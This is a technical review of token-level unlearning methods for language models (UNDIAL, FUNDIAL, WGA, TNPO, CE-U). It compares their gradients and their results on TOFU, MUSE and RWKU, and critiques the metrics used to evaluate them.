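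| Model (125 million parameters) | EL | MAUVE | Perplexity | Repetition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17 | 0.035 | 0.503 |
| GA, 1 epoch | 0.174 | 0.573 | 15 | 0.053 | 0.499 |
| GA, 3 epochs | 0.092 | 0.119 | 10 | 0.163 | 0.489 |
| NPO, 1 epoch | 0.114 | 0.685 | 27 | 0.077 | 0.515 |
| NPO, 2 epochs | 0.038 | 0.026 | 18 | 0.138 | 0.421 |
| UNDIAL, g = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 33 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
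| UNDIAL, g = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 66 | 0.005 | 0.499 |
| UNDIAL, g = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 65 | 0.005 | 0.498 |

When EL is about half its original value, UNDIAL and NPO are nearly tied, with NPO slightly ahead on MAUVE and perplexity, and GA is already far behind. UNDIAL's advantage appears with deeper forgetting. At g = 10, it removes more memorized text than two epochs of NPO and still has a MAUVE of 0.450, against NPO's 0.026. The comparison is a little unfair to NPO, which is shown only at one and two epochs. Intermediate settings might have given a better trade-off, and Dong and colleagues accept that careful tuning can make NPO competitive.

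Raising g from 10 to 30 changes almost nothing, because the target formula already puts the target probability near zero at g = 10 for all but the most confident tokens.

Deeper forgetting makes the generated text worse, which is easy to miss in the paper. Accuracy on the benchmarks barely moves, but MAUVE falls by 37% and perplexity almost quadruples. Dong and colleagues mark MAUVE in red only when it has dropped by more than half, so UNDIAL's drop is unmarked. Given the opening of an article about a video game, the g = 10 model writes that players "use their equipment and equipment to perform operations", then rambles about game modes and team sizes. This is recognizably English and stays near the subject, which is much better than GA's endless "the". The original model's continuation is also flawed and includes a made-up link to a Google document.

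A sample from the forget set, the header of a translation file for a business program, shows the intended effect. The header includes a translator's name and email address, which the untouched model reproduces. With g = 10, the model instead makes up a long comment about how the program's translation teams work.

### Larger GPT-Neo models

In the appendix, Dong and colleagues repeat the experiment on models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. For the largest model they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives full fine-tuning results for the 1.3-billion model, but LoRA did about as well on it.

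| Model | g | EL | MAUVE | Perplexity | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | Untouched | 0.344 | 0.781 | 10.5 | 0.953 |
| 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.111 | 0.772 | 12.7 | 0.795 |
| 1.3 billion | 10 | 0.070 | 0.736 | 15.3 | 0.777 |
| 2.7 billion | Untouched | 0.389 | 0.800 | 9.4 | 0.966 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 0.151 | 0.795 | 10.0 | 0.803 |
| 2.7 billion | 10 | 0.089 | 0.774 | 10.8 | 0.768 |

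The loss of fluency is much smaller here. At g = 10, MAUVE falls by 6% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 3% in the 2.7-billion one. The first preprint suggests that larger models can more easily produce alternatives. This may be true, since they also lose less fluency when EL is held at about 0.1 for all three sizes. But larger models also forget less at the same g. At g = 10, EL is 0.019 in the smallest model and 0.089 in the largest. Larger models tend to be more confident about what they have memorized, and subtracting a fixed amount has the least effect on tokens predicted with high confidence.

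The last column, which supports the same conclusion, shows how often the model's top prediction is the correct next token when the prompt contains the real text up to that point. After unlearning, the two models still get more than three-quarters of these predictions right. Some are easy, such as the next token in a standard file header. Even so, EL may be low partly because one wrong token can make the rest of a generated continuation diverge from the original, while someone who can supply the correct prefix could still recover much of the passage.

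### Restricting the loss to nouns and names

Ordinary UNDIAL marks down every token in a passage, including "the" and "of". Dong and colleagues also tested a focused variant, FUNDIAL, which adds a switch to the loss:

L = Σ_t s_t H(q_t, p_t)

The switch s_t is 1 if the token at position t is a key token and 0 if it isn't. spaCy, a standard language-processing tool, picks out the key tokens, which are either nouns or named entities such as people and places. The model gets no training signal at other positions, so the loss doesn't directly teach it to avoid function words.

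On the smallest GPT-Neo model, both versions gave a better trade-off between EL and MAUVE than ordinary UNDIAL. This fits Eldan and Russinovich's observation that most next-token predictions depend on general knowledge of the language, not on the text to be forgotten. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) also changes the model's probabilities only at selected tokens, to prevent word-for-word copying without removing the meaning.

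Nouns and names are a crude proxy for sensitive information. In "Hina Ameen was arrested in Karachi", FUNDIAL would skip "arrested", the most sensitive word, because it is a verb. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest using a detector for private information instead.

### MUSE-News without retain data

Dong and colleagues ran a harder test on the news half of MUSE, using Llama-2 7B trained with LoRA. They gave UNDIAL no retain data, arguing in the first preprint that the model's own predictions can replace it. Each target preserves the relative probabilities of all tokens except one, so training on the forget set also reinforces much of what the model has learned about language, but only in contexts that occur in the forget set.

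GA and NPO collapsed during training, but UNDIAL settled at a stable distance from MUSE's reference models on both the forget set and the retain set. This held for values of g from 2 to 16 and at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.0001. A larger g, which subtracts more, mostly added damage on this data. Values of 2, 4 and 8 ended at about the same distance on the forget set, but larger values ended further from the reference on the retain set.

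For MUSE's test of larger forget sets, Lee and colleagues increased the set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. For the test of repeated requests, they split the larger set into four parts, which the model unlearned one after another. Both tests measure utility, meaning how well the model answers questions about the retained news. Utility starts at about 0.55. As the forget set grew, UNDIAL kept most of its utility, while GA and NPO dropped sharply. Across the four requests, UNDIAL stayed above 0.4, while the baselines fell close to zero even with retain data.

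These results are impressive, but neither plot shows how much the models forgot, so a model that had unlearned nothing would do best on both. Dong and colleagues also took the baseline scores from the MUSE paper without rerunning those methods with LoRA. Since LoRA limits how training can change a model, it may account for some of UNDIAL's stability.

### Stable training and lost knowledge

UNDIAL's fixed target prevents the unlimited push that ruins models under GA, which partly justifies Dong and colleagues' claim that a developer can stop at any point without risking degradation. But training can still settle smoothly at a model that writes worse than the original, as it did with the smallest GPT-Neo. Dong and colleagues were more cautious in the first preprint, where they reported that MAUVE kept declining when the learning rate was too high and described an optional rule for stopping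 early if perplexity on other text rises by more than 3%.

Vasilev and colleagues tested UNDIAL on MUSE-News and reported scores for both forgetting and retention. They also added a retain term, which should have helped preserve the model's other abilities.

| Model | Learning rate | g | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | 63.3 | 55.0 |
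| Retrained | – | – | 33.9 | 52.3 |
| UNDIAL | 0.00001 | 2 | 58.3 | 52.6 |
| UNDIAL | 0.00001 | 4 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| UNDIAL | 0.00001 | 8 | 56.0 | 48.6 |
| UNDIAL | 0.0001 | 2 | 25.9 | 30.8 |
| UNDIAL | 0.0001 | 4 | 18.7 | 26.5 |

At the lower learning rate, the model keeps nearly everything, including most of what it should have forgotten. At the higher one, it forgets more than the retrained model and loses about half of the knowledge it should have kept. The learning rate matters far more than g. None of the five settings collapses to zero, but all remain far from the retrained model. The privacy-leakage score stays between −97 and −100 in every run, so a membership attack could still identify the forgotten articles almost perfectly.

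Vasilev and colleagues tested UNDIAL without retain data on RWKU, a benchmark on forgetting famous people, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. UNDIAL lowered the model's score on questions about those people from 68 to between 57 and 61 across a fiftyfold range of learning rates. GA lowered it to 39 and did less damage to knowledge of related subjects than UNDIAL did at its two highest learning rates. Raising UNDIAL's learning rate to the top of the range removed no more knowledge of the famous people, but accuracy on general trivia questions fell from 62 to 49.

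## WGA: weighting each token by the model's confidence in it

UNDIAL replaces gradient ascent (GA) with a fixed target. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) keeps GA but reduces its strength token by token. Wang and colleagues, who presented WGA at ICLR 2025, developed it by measuring how each unlearning loss affects the model during training.

### The G-effect

A benchmark score taken at the end of unlearning combines the effects of the forget loss, the retain loss and every training step, so it's hard to tell which of them caused a bad score. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much a single step on one loss would improve or worsen the model's performance on one set of text. They call this the gradient effect, or G-effect.

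Let L be the unlearning loss and R the model's error on some text, for example its ordinary next-token loss. A training step of size η changes the model's weights by −η∇L. If the step is small, the error changes by about

ΔR ≈ −η e,  where e = ∇L · ∇R

The G-effect, e, is the dot product of the two gradients. A positive value means that the step lowers the error, so the model gets better at that text, and a negative value means that the model gets worse. Unlearning should therefore have a negative G-effect on the forget set and a positive, or at least near-zero, G-effect on the retain set.

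For GA, the G-effect on the forget set reached about −3.5 × 10⁵. When R is the next-token loss on the forget set, its gradient is the exact opposite of GA's, so e is minus the squared length of the gradient and is expected to be negative. A value of −3.5 × 10⁵ corresponds to a length of about 590, which is very large. The G-effect on the retain set was also negative and of similar size. This is more worrying, because each step at that point in training was making the model worse at the text it should keep about as fast as at the text it should forget.

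A dot product is a sum over the model's weights, so it can be split up by layer. Wang and colleagues found that unlearning affected the bottom layers, those nearest the input, more than the others. They attribute this to the chain rule, because large gradients accumulate as they pass back through the network. They saw the same pattern with many other unlearning losses. Every later layer builds on what the bottom layers compute, which may help explain why the damage spreads to unrelated text.

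The paper also measured retain losses on their own. The ordinary next-token loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's predictions with the reference model's, both had a positive G-effect on the retain set. The effect was larger overall for KL, so the paper favors it. Both losses affected the forget set far less than the unlearning losses did, so a retain term is unlikely to undo the forgetting.

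The G-effect's definition limits its use. It describes one small step from the model's current weights, so a curve of G-effects doesn't add up to a prediction of the final model. It also needs a differentiable measure of error, which rules out extraction strength (ES) because ES depends on which token is most probable at each position. It uses the raw gradient, while the training software may rescale that gradient before updating the weights. Capping the gradient's length at 1, as Wang and colleagues did in their benchmark runs, would shrink a gradient of length 590 by a factor of 590. The cap shrinks the effects on the forget and retain sets equally, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the size of either effect.

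### A push that fades

WGA multiplies each token's log-probability by a power of the probability itself:

L_WGA = Σ_t w_t log p_t,  where w_t = p_t^a

Here p_t is the model's current probability for the forget-set token at position t, and a is a positive setting. With a = 0 every weight would be 1 and the loss would be plain GA. For a single target token, a step of size η now changes the logit by

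Δz_y = −η p_y^a (1 − p_y)

The table gives the size of this push for η = 1.

| Probability of target token | GA | WGA, a = 1 | WGA, a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.000009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 |

GA and WGA push on a token about equally while the model still gives it high probability. As the model forgets the token, GA's push keeps growing, while WGA's grows for a while and then fades. This works like early stopping applied to each token separately. The push on "Karachi" can fade while the model is still forgetting the author's name, so the developer doesn't have to find a single step at which to stop the whole run.

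Wang and colleagues chose the weight to counteract the factor 1/p_y in GA's gradient, and with a = 1 it cancels that factor exactly. GA's gradient with respect to the logits doesn't contain 1/p_y, so there the weight instead reduces the push on tokens the model has already forgotten, which GA would push at full strength.

The push never stops completely. Once p_y is small, the push is roughly p_y^a, so reaching a probability ten times lower takes about 10^a times as many steps, which is ten times as many with a = 1 and 100,000 times as many with a = 5. Dong and colleagues object that negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the drift without ending it, and in principle the same objection applies to WGA. With a large a, the drift is too slow to matter for a token considered alone, but in a real model, training on other tokens can keep lowering this token's probability through shared parameters.

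If a is large, the push may instead fade too early. Suppose it has nearly vanished when the probability of Karachi is 0.30 and that of Lahore is 0.60. Karachi is no longer the most probable token, so ES would count it as forgotten. But chatbots usually sample from their probabilities, and this one would still answer "Karachi" three times in ten. When Yang and colleagues varied the exponent on TOFU, higher values preserved more of the retain set and removed less of the forget set.

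### The missing stop-gradient

The formula for WGA is incomplete as printed above. The weight depends on the model, and if the programmer differentiates the whole expression, the weight contributes a gradient of its own:

d/dp (p^a log p) = p^(a−1) (1 + a log p)

This is zero at p = e^(−1/a), which is about 0.82 when a = 5. Training lowers the token's probability if it is above that value and raises it if it is below, so the probability would settle there, where the loss is lowest.

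The result would be close to useless for unlearning. The probability of "Karachi", which starts at 0.83 in the running example, would barely change. A memorized token at 0.99 would fall to 0.82 and remain the model's first choice. If all 20 tokens of an answer fell to 0.82, the model would still output the whole answer, with an ES of 1. Worse, the model would get better at predicting tokens it had only half learned, because their probabilities would rise towards 0.82.

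A stop-gradient on the weight prevents this. With the weight held constant, the gradient is p^(a−1)∇p, which always points in the direction of ∇p. Wang and colleagues give this gradient on their conference poster, so they evidently treat the weight as a constant. However, the loss printed beside it has no stop-gradient marked, and neither does the version in *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), which combines WGA with two ways of selecting or weighting tokens. Implementing either loss as printed with automatic differentiation will produce a different method.

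There is a way to write WGA that avoids the problem. The gradient p^(a−1)∇p is also the gradient of p^a/a, so a programmer can use

L = Σ_t p_t^a / a

and differentiate it normally. With a = 1, this is just the sum of the probabilities of the unwanted tokens. Unlike GA's loss, it can't go below zero.

As with NPO, that floor limits how large a rise in retain loss the forget loss can offset. WGA's forget loss starts at no more than 1/a per token, so if the total loss doesn't rise, the average retain loss can rise by at most 1/(aλ). With a = 5 and λ = 1, that is 0.2 per token, compared with about 0.7 for NPO with β = 0.1 and 20-token answers. An average rise of 0.2 can still do noticeable harm, because one wrong token in twenty is enough to make an exact answer wrong.

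### One weight per token or one per answer

NPO's weight also shrinks as the model forgets. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the weights fell to about zero after 17 steps, which they too describe as a form of early stopping. They also found that NPO gave larger weights to answers that the model could unlearn with less harm to the retain set. However, Yang and colleagues later interpreted the weights as mostly reflecting how much the model has left to forget.

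The problem is that NPO uses a single weight for the whole answer. Take a 20-token answer in which the model originally gave every token a probability of 0.99. Suppose training has reduced the tenth token's probability to one in a million and left the others unchanged. The whole answer is now about a million times less likely. With β = 1, NPO's weight has fallen to 0.000002, so it has effectively stopped unlearning the other 19 tokens, even though each still has a probability of 0.99. Given the first ten tokens, the model can still produce the remaining ten, so ES is 0.5.

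Lowering β to 0.1 raises NPO's weight on every token to about 0.4. The push on a logit is the weight times 1 − p, which is 0.4 for the token already forgotten and 0.004 for each token still at 0.99. NPO therefore pushes a hundred times harder on the one token that needs no more unlearning. WGA with a = 1 pushes harder on the tokens that still need it, with a push of 0.01 on each of them and 0.000001 on the forgotten token.

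Wang and colleagues repaired NPO in the same spirit. Their token-wise NPO (TNPO) keeps NPO's formula for the weight but applies it to each token separately:

w_t = 2p_t^a / (p_t^a + p_ref,t^a)

TNPO and WGA give similar weights to memorized tokens. If the reference model gave a token a probability near 1 and the current model gives it 0.01, the weights with a = 1 are 0.02 and 0.01. They differ on tokens that had a low probability to begin with. A token that starts at 0.10 has a TNPO weight of 1, because its probability has not yet changed, while WGA gives it 0.10. TNPO therefore puts more weight than WGA on suppressing tokens that the model had not memorized. The weighted version, WTNPO, adds a confidence weight like WGA's to correct for this.

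Based on G-effects, Wang and colleagues consider WGA better than GA, and TNPO better than NPO, at both forgetting and retention. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) also describes WGA as more effective than NPO's weighting of whole answers, but says that methods based on GA and NPO still produce "spurious unlearning", in which the model only appears to forget.

WGA and NPO differ in more than the unit they weight, so comparing them can't settle whether the unit is responsible for their different results. Yang and colleagues isolated the unit's effect by using WGA's weight throughout and applying it to single tokens, groups of tokens with similar weights, whole answers or whole training batches. Raising the exponent protected the retain set in all four versions, but with whole answers or batches it also notably reduced forgetting. Finer units generally gave a better trade-off between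 forgetting and retention. Wang is also an author of this paper, so it is not independent support for WGA.

Selecting tokens outright seems to work less well than weighting them gradually. In an earlier study of evaluation methods, Wang and colleagues trained with GA and a KL retain term but updated only some of the tokens, to spare those the model had already unlearned. This hurt Llama-2-7B on the 5% TOFU task, where ES on the forget set was 0.35 with selection and 0.10 without it, at nearly the same retention. Selection helped the smaller Phi-1.5 model on two of three tasks and hurt it on the third, and they concluded that the method was unreliable.

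Confidence is only a rough sign of memorization, and finer weighting doesn't fix this. In "Hina Ameen was born in Karachi", the model may give "in" a high probability because "born in" is common English, and "Karachi" a high probability because it memorized the sentence. WGA gives both tokens a high weight, so it also suppresses the ordinary phrase unless training on the retain set preserves it.

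### Results on TOFU

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on TOFU, with KL regularization on the retain set. These are the ES scores for Llama-2-7B when forgetting 5% of the data.

| Method | ES, retain set (higher is better) | ES, forget set (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.774 |
| GA | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.175 | 0.076 |
| WGA | 0.471 | 0.005 |

WGA removes almost all the memorized text, while NPO leaves some memorized tokens in place. WGA also keeps 57% of the original score on the retain set, compared with 21% for NPO and 4% for GA. The argument about token weights predicts both of these differences between WGA and NPO.

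The size of the gap depends heavily on tuning. In an earlier evaluation study, Wang and colleagues used a Llama-2-7B model with the same starting scores, 0.828 and 0.774, but tuned the older methods much more extensively. They recommended a retain weight of 20 for NPO, which the comparison with WGA did not use.

The study also dealt with the awkward fact that one method often forgets more while another retains more. After unlearning, the researchers averaged the new model's weights with the original model's:

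mixed weights = (1 − α) × original + α × unlearned

They then chose the largest α that kept the retain-set ES close to its original value, and compared the methods only by how much each made the model forget. The scores changed smoothly with α, whereas they were sensitive to an unlearning method's usual settings, which often failed to restore retention even after intensive tuning.

On these terms, NPO scored 0.721 on the retain set and 0.110 on the forget set. GA with a KL term scored 0.721 and 0.095, so it forgot slightly more than NPO at the same retention, despite its very poor results in the table above. GA without a retain term lost nearly all of its unlearning when its retention was restored to 0.778. Its forget-set score rose to 0.703, barely below where it began.

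The evaluation study did not include WGA, so there is no matching figure for it. In the table, the well-tuned NPO model keeps far more of the retain set than the WGA model (0.721 against 0.471) but also leaves far more of the forgotten text (0.110 against 0.005). A developer could mix the WGA model with the original too, and the result might beat NPO on both measures, but the published scores don't establish that. In later runs by Yang and colleagues, which used the ordinary next-token loss as the retain term, WGA did better than NPO on the 5% task, scoring 0.66 against 0.58 on the retain set with almost nothing left of the forget set. On the 10% task, the two methods retained about the same amount.

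### When NPO has the better forget quality

The ranking can reverse when the measure is forget quality (FQ), TOFU's test of whether the unlearned model resembles one that never saw the forget set. NPO has better FQ than WGA in some of Wang and colleagues' results. In Yang and colleagues' runs on the 5% task, Llama-2-7B had an FQ of 0.05 under NPO and about 8 × 10⁻⁸ under WGA, but WGA scored higher with Phi-1.5.

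Wang and colleagues reply that FQ doesn't suit their goal of full removal because it penalizes a model for forgetting more than a retrained model would. Yang and colleagues make the same argument and add that a model can unlearn very well and still have a low FQ.

The reply is consistent, and it is probably right for dangerous knowledge. It is much weaker for privacy, where an FQ of 8 × 10⁻⁸ is a clear failure to remove the data's influence. NPO's score of 0.05 is borderline, so it isn't a convincing success either. Using ES as the main measure favours WGA, just as using FQ favours methods that stop sooner.

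WGA still requires regularization on retain data, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The confidence weight limits how long the model trains on each unwanted token, but it does not account for what else depends on the same parameters. Even with the KL term, Llama-2-7B lost 43% of its ES on TOFU's retain set, which contains the same kind of questions as the forget set.

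## CE-U: removing the target token from the training target

WGA weakens gradient ascent (GA) on tokens the model has already forgotten, but gives the model nothing to predict in their place. CE-U (cross-entropy unlearning) instead trains the model towards a target distribution, as UNDIAL does. Yang published it in March 2025 as a method that needs no reference model, replacement answers or retain data.

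### A target that moves with the model

CE-U treats each token in the forget set as follows:

1. Run the current model to get a logit for every possible next token.
2. Set the target token's logit to minus infinity and leave the others alone.
3. Apply softmax. The target token gets a probability of zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion until they sum to one.
4. Hold this distribution constant with a stop-gradient and train the model towards it with cross-entropy.

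In symbols,

q_y = 0

q_i = p_i / (1 − p_y)  for every other token i

L_CE-U = −Σ_i q_i log p_i

In the example with four cities, CE-U's first target gives Lahore 0.67, Cairo 0.24 and Oslo 0.09. UNDIAL with g = 10 has almost the same target, but its teacher is frozen, while CE-U rebuilds the target from the current model at every step. The table shows the effect of applying steps of size 1 directly to the logits.

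| Steps taken | p(Karachi) | p(Lahore) | Lahore's share of the next target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Lahore starts out more likely than the other alternatives, so its logit rises fastest, and the next target gives it a larger share. It begins 2.7 times as likely as Cairo and ends 13 times as likely. Under UNDIAL's frozen target, the ratio would return to 2.7.

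Nothing in CE-U's loss keeps the model close to its original state. It only requires that "Karachi" have zero probability, so a model that answers with gibberish satisfies it as well as one that answers "Lahore".

### The gradient

The p − q rule gives the gradient on each logit:

∂L/∂z_y = p_y

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − p_i/(1 − p_y) = −p_i p_y/(1 − p_y)

Both expressions are GA's gradient multiplied by p_y/(1 − p_y), the odds of the target token. When the token's probability is 0.99, CE-U pushes its logit down by 0.99 and GA by 0.01. At a probability of 0.01 these values are reversed, and at 0.50 the two gradients are equal.

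Yang argues that unlearning should behave this way, with a strong correction while the model is confident and a weak one once it has forgotten. The weak correction on forgotten tokens addresses GA's main fault. Like WGA's correction with a = 1, it shrinks as the token's probability falls but never reaches zero.

CE-U's strong push on confident tokens is harder to defend. A model fine-tuned on TOFU gives the tokens of a memorized answer an average probability of about 0.99, so CE-U starts at nearly full strength on all of them, including "was", "born" and "in".

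### An older loss with the same gradient

CE-U makes the same updates as a loss from 2019. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. They penalized tokens that had already appeared in the preceding text with the unlikelihood loss:

L_UL = −log(1 − p_y)

Here y is the token to avoid. The derivative of this loss with respect to p_y is 1/(1 − p_y). From the softmax formula, the derivative of p_y is p_y(1 − p_y) with respect to its own logit and −p_y p_i with respect to any other. Multiplying gives

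∂L_UL/∂z_y = p_y

∂L_UL/∂z_i = −p_i p_y/(1 − p_y)

These gradients are identical to CE-U's, and Welleck and colleagues derive them in their appendix. With the same data and settings, the two losses would therefore produce the same model. Yang does not cite their paper.

The values of the losses do differ. Since p_i = (1 − p_y) q_i for every token other than y, CE-U's loss can be rewritten as

L_CE-U = −log(1 − p_y) − Σ_i q_i log q_i

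The last term is the entropy of the target, which measures how evenly the target spreads its probability. The stop-gradient holds this term constant. Without the stop-gradient, training also lowers the entropy, which makes the model more certain of whichever alternative token is already most probable.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is cross-entropy minus the target distribution's entropy. Replacing cross-entropy with KL divergence therefore leaves exactly −log(1 − p_y), and the gradient is the same with or without the stop-gradient. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes a forget loss that applies KL divergence to a distribution with the target token removed. If the model in training supplies both distributions, this is also the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p_y).

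Yang's version, CE-U, has a practical advantage for thoroughly memorized text because it works from the logits and never computes 1 − p_y. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability of 0.99999999 to 1, so a program that does this subtraction gets zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

### What is known about unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues always combined the penalty with ordinary training on the correct next token. When their model generated text by always choosing the most probable token, 43% of its four-word sequences were repeats. Penalizing tokens from the preceding text reduced this to 27%, and also penalizing repeats in the model's own output reduced it to 5%. Perplexity rose only from 24.6 to 25.6, so the loss did little damage to the model's predictions. But CE-U on its own lacks the ordinary training term that was there to protect them.

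Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, identify the cost of pushing hardest on confident tokens. They were training models to avoid careless reasoning in mathematics. Tokens with a probability above 0.9 are mostly punctuation, prepositions and parts of fixed phrases, so unlikelihood training pushes hardest on the tokens that hold sentences together. Their replacement for the penalty, 1/(2 − p), has the gradient

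p(1 − p) / (2 − p)²

This is largest at a probability of about 0.67 and shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) had already used a similar loss, −log(1 − p/2), to remove one participant's data from a jointly trained model. Its gradient, p(1 − p)/(2 − p), is only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so unlearning starts slowly.

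Another objection to unlikelihood training, that its gradients can explode, rests on a misreading of the gradient. The absolute values of the gradients on all the logits sum to 2p_y, which can never exceed 2. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) warns of an explosion because the gradients on the non-target tokens contain the factor p_y/(1 − p_y), which is 99 at p_y = 0.99. But each of these gradients is also multiplied by its token's probability, and those probabilities sum to only 0.01, so the gradients total 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 in absolute value. The paper suggests giving the penalty a weight as low as 0.0001 to prevent the explosion, which leaves the penalty with very little influence.

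### General CE-U: a score between learning and unlearning

Yang also proposes General CE-U, which mixes CE-U's target with the ordinary training target. A score r between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

q_y = r

q_i = (1 − r) p_i / (1 − p_y)  for every other token i

Setting r = 1 gives ordinary training on the token, and r = 0 gives CE-U. The gradient on the target token's logit is p_y − r, so training stops when the token's probability reaches r. Vasilev and colleagues' Unilogit uses the same target with r = 1/|V|.

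A suitable r could make the method better at influence removal. If a model trained without Hina Ameen's biography would predict Karachi 10% of the time, r = 0.10 is the right score for that token. The developer does not have that model, so r is difficult to find. Yang's published experiments all use plain CE-U.

A developer can also supply the score as a raw logit, with minus infinity for unlearning and plus infinity for ordinary learning. The sample code for this option checks whether the score is infinite but ignores the sign, so it uses the ordinary training target in both cases. This is a serious error because entering minus infinity to erase a token would train the model to memorize it. The code for scores between 0 and 1 and the separate function for plain CE-U are both correct.

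### The proposal for reinforcement learning

Yang suggests that General CE-U could replace the GA-like parts of two algorithms. One is DPO's term for the rejected answer. The other is in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. GRPO lowers the probability of below-average answers, which is also a weighted form of GA. Yang would use a reward scaled between 0 and 1 as the score r for every token in an answer.

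The paper includes no experiment on this proposal, which also has a conceptual problem. A reward measures how good an answer is, while r is the probability that a token should end up with. If a good answer earns a reward of 0.9, general CE-U would lower the probability of every token in it that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99. GRPO would reinforce the same answer if its reward were above the group's average.

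Later work on reasoning gives some indirect evidence. Pei and colleagues' full method raised the average score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven mathematics benchmarks by 7.5 percentage points. Unlike plain unlikelihood, the method used the milder penalty, penalized a token only when a prompt to reason carelessly made that token more likely, and included a KL term to keep the model near its starting point. Without the KL term, training collapsed at around step 120.

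Mu and colleagues trained models on correct solutions as usual, but added an unlikelihood loss on confident wrong ones. The added loss slightly lowered average accuracy after fine-tuning, from 26.2% to 25.6% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 38.8% to 37.0% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Neither experiment tests Yang's proposal, but Pei and colleagues' results suggest that CE-U would need safeguards in reinforcement learning too.

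### TOFU without retain data

Yang tested CE-U on TOFU using only the forget set. The table gives the main results for Llama-2-7B. Word overlap is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model's answer contains in the same order.

| Forget set | Learning rate | Epoch | Overlap, retain set | Overlap, forget set | MU | FQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00004 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.0005 |
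| 1% | 0.00004 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.000002 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 5% | 0.000002 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.00004 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 0.00004 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.00004 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The 1% run, which was meant to remove two authors and keep the other 198, had an overlap of 0.59 on the retain set. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scores 0.36 on TOFU's questions before it has learned anything about the authors, because a wrong answer still shares words with the right one. Measured from that baseline, the run lost about 63% of what the model had learned from fine-tuning about the 198 authors.

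The 5% run lost a similar share. Its overlap on the forget set also fell to 0.23, well below the 0.36 of a model never trained on these authors. A score that low fits the goal of full removal but not that of influence removal.

On the 10% task, after one epoch of CE-U, the model had lost as much knowledge of the authors it was meant to keep as of those it was meant to forget. A second epoch, about 13 more updates, destroyed the model.

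### What the p-values mean

An FQ of 0.16 means that if the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models came from the same distribution, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear 16% of the time, which is too often to tell the models apart. An FQ of 0.002 means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about once in 500 tries, so the test easily detects the unlearned model.

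The 1% run passed the test largely because the 1% task has only 40 questions, which makes the test weak. Its FQ of 0.16 corresponds to a gap of 0.25 between the two cumulative distributions. On the 5% task, which has 200 questions, an FQ of 0.002 corresponds to a smaller gap, about 0.19, so the higher FQ doesn't mean that the 1% run came closer to the retrained model. A gap of 0.25 on the 5% task would have given an FQ of about 0.000007.

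The FQ of 0.72 on the 10% task is even more misleading. As the model broke down, its average truth ratio on the forget set rose from 0.59 after the first epoch to 0.69 after the second and 0.79 after the third. After the second epoch, the distribution of ratios happened to be close to the retrained model's, but the model had an MU of 0.06 and could answer almost nothing. The distributions no longer matched after the third epoch.

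### Why model utility hides the loss

In the 1% run, overlap on the retain set fell from 0.98 to 0.59, but MU fell only from 0.62 to 0.61. MU is a harmonic mean of nine scores, only three of which come from the retain set, and a harmonic mean changes little when a high score drops to a middling one. The fall in overlap alone would have lowered MU only to 0.60.

Increases in other scores then hid part of the damage. The probability score rose from 0.45 to 0.52 for questions about real authors and from 0.42 to 0.49 for general facts. For these two sets, TOFU measures the probability of the right answer relative to a few listed wrong ones, so the score can rise without the model learning anything if the wrong answers lose more probability than the right one.

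On the 5% task, MU improved at first, reaching 0.68 after five epochs. By the time it had fallen back to 0.61, close to where it started, overlap on the retain set had dropped to 0.56, a decline that a developer watching only MU would have missed.

### The skipped token and "Honorable member"

Yang's training code skips the first token of every answer. This began as a bug in how the code aligned logits with labels. Yang noticed that it improved the results and kept it, reasoning that the first token mostly reflects the style of the response rather than facts about the author. The paper doesn't report how large the improvement was.

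The explanation is plausible, and Pei and colleagues' objection also applies here. If sparing one token that carries no facts helps, CE-U probably does harm at the many other answer positions that contain only ordinary grammar. Similarly, Dong and colleagues found that UNDIAL worked better on the smallest GPT-Neo model when it acted only on nouns and names.

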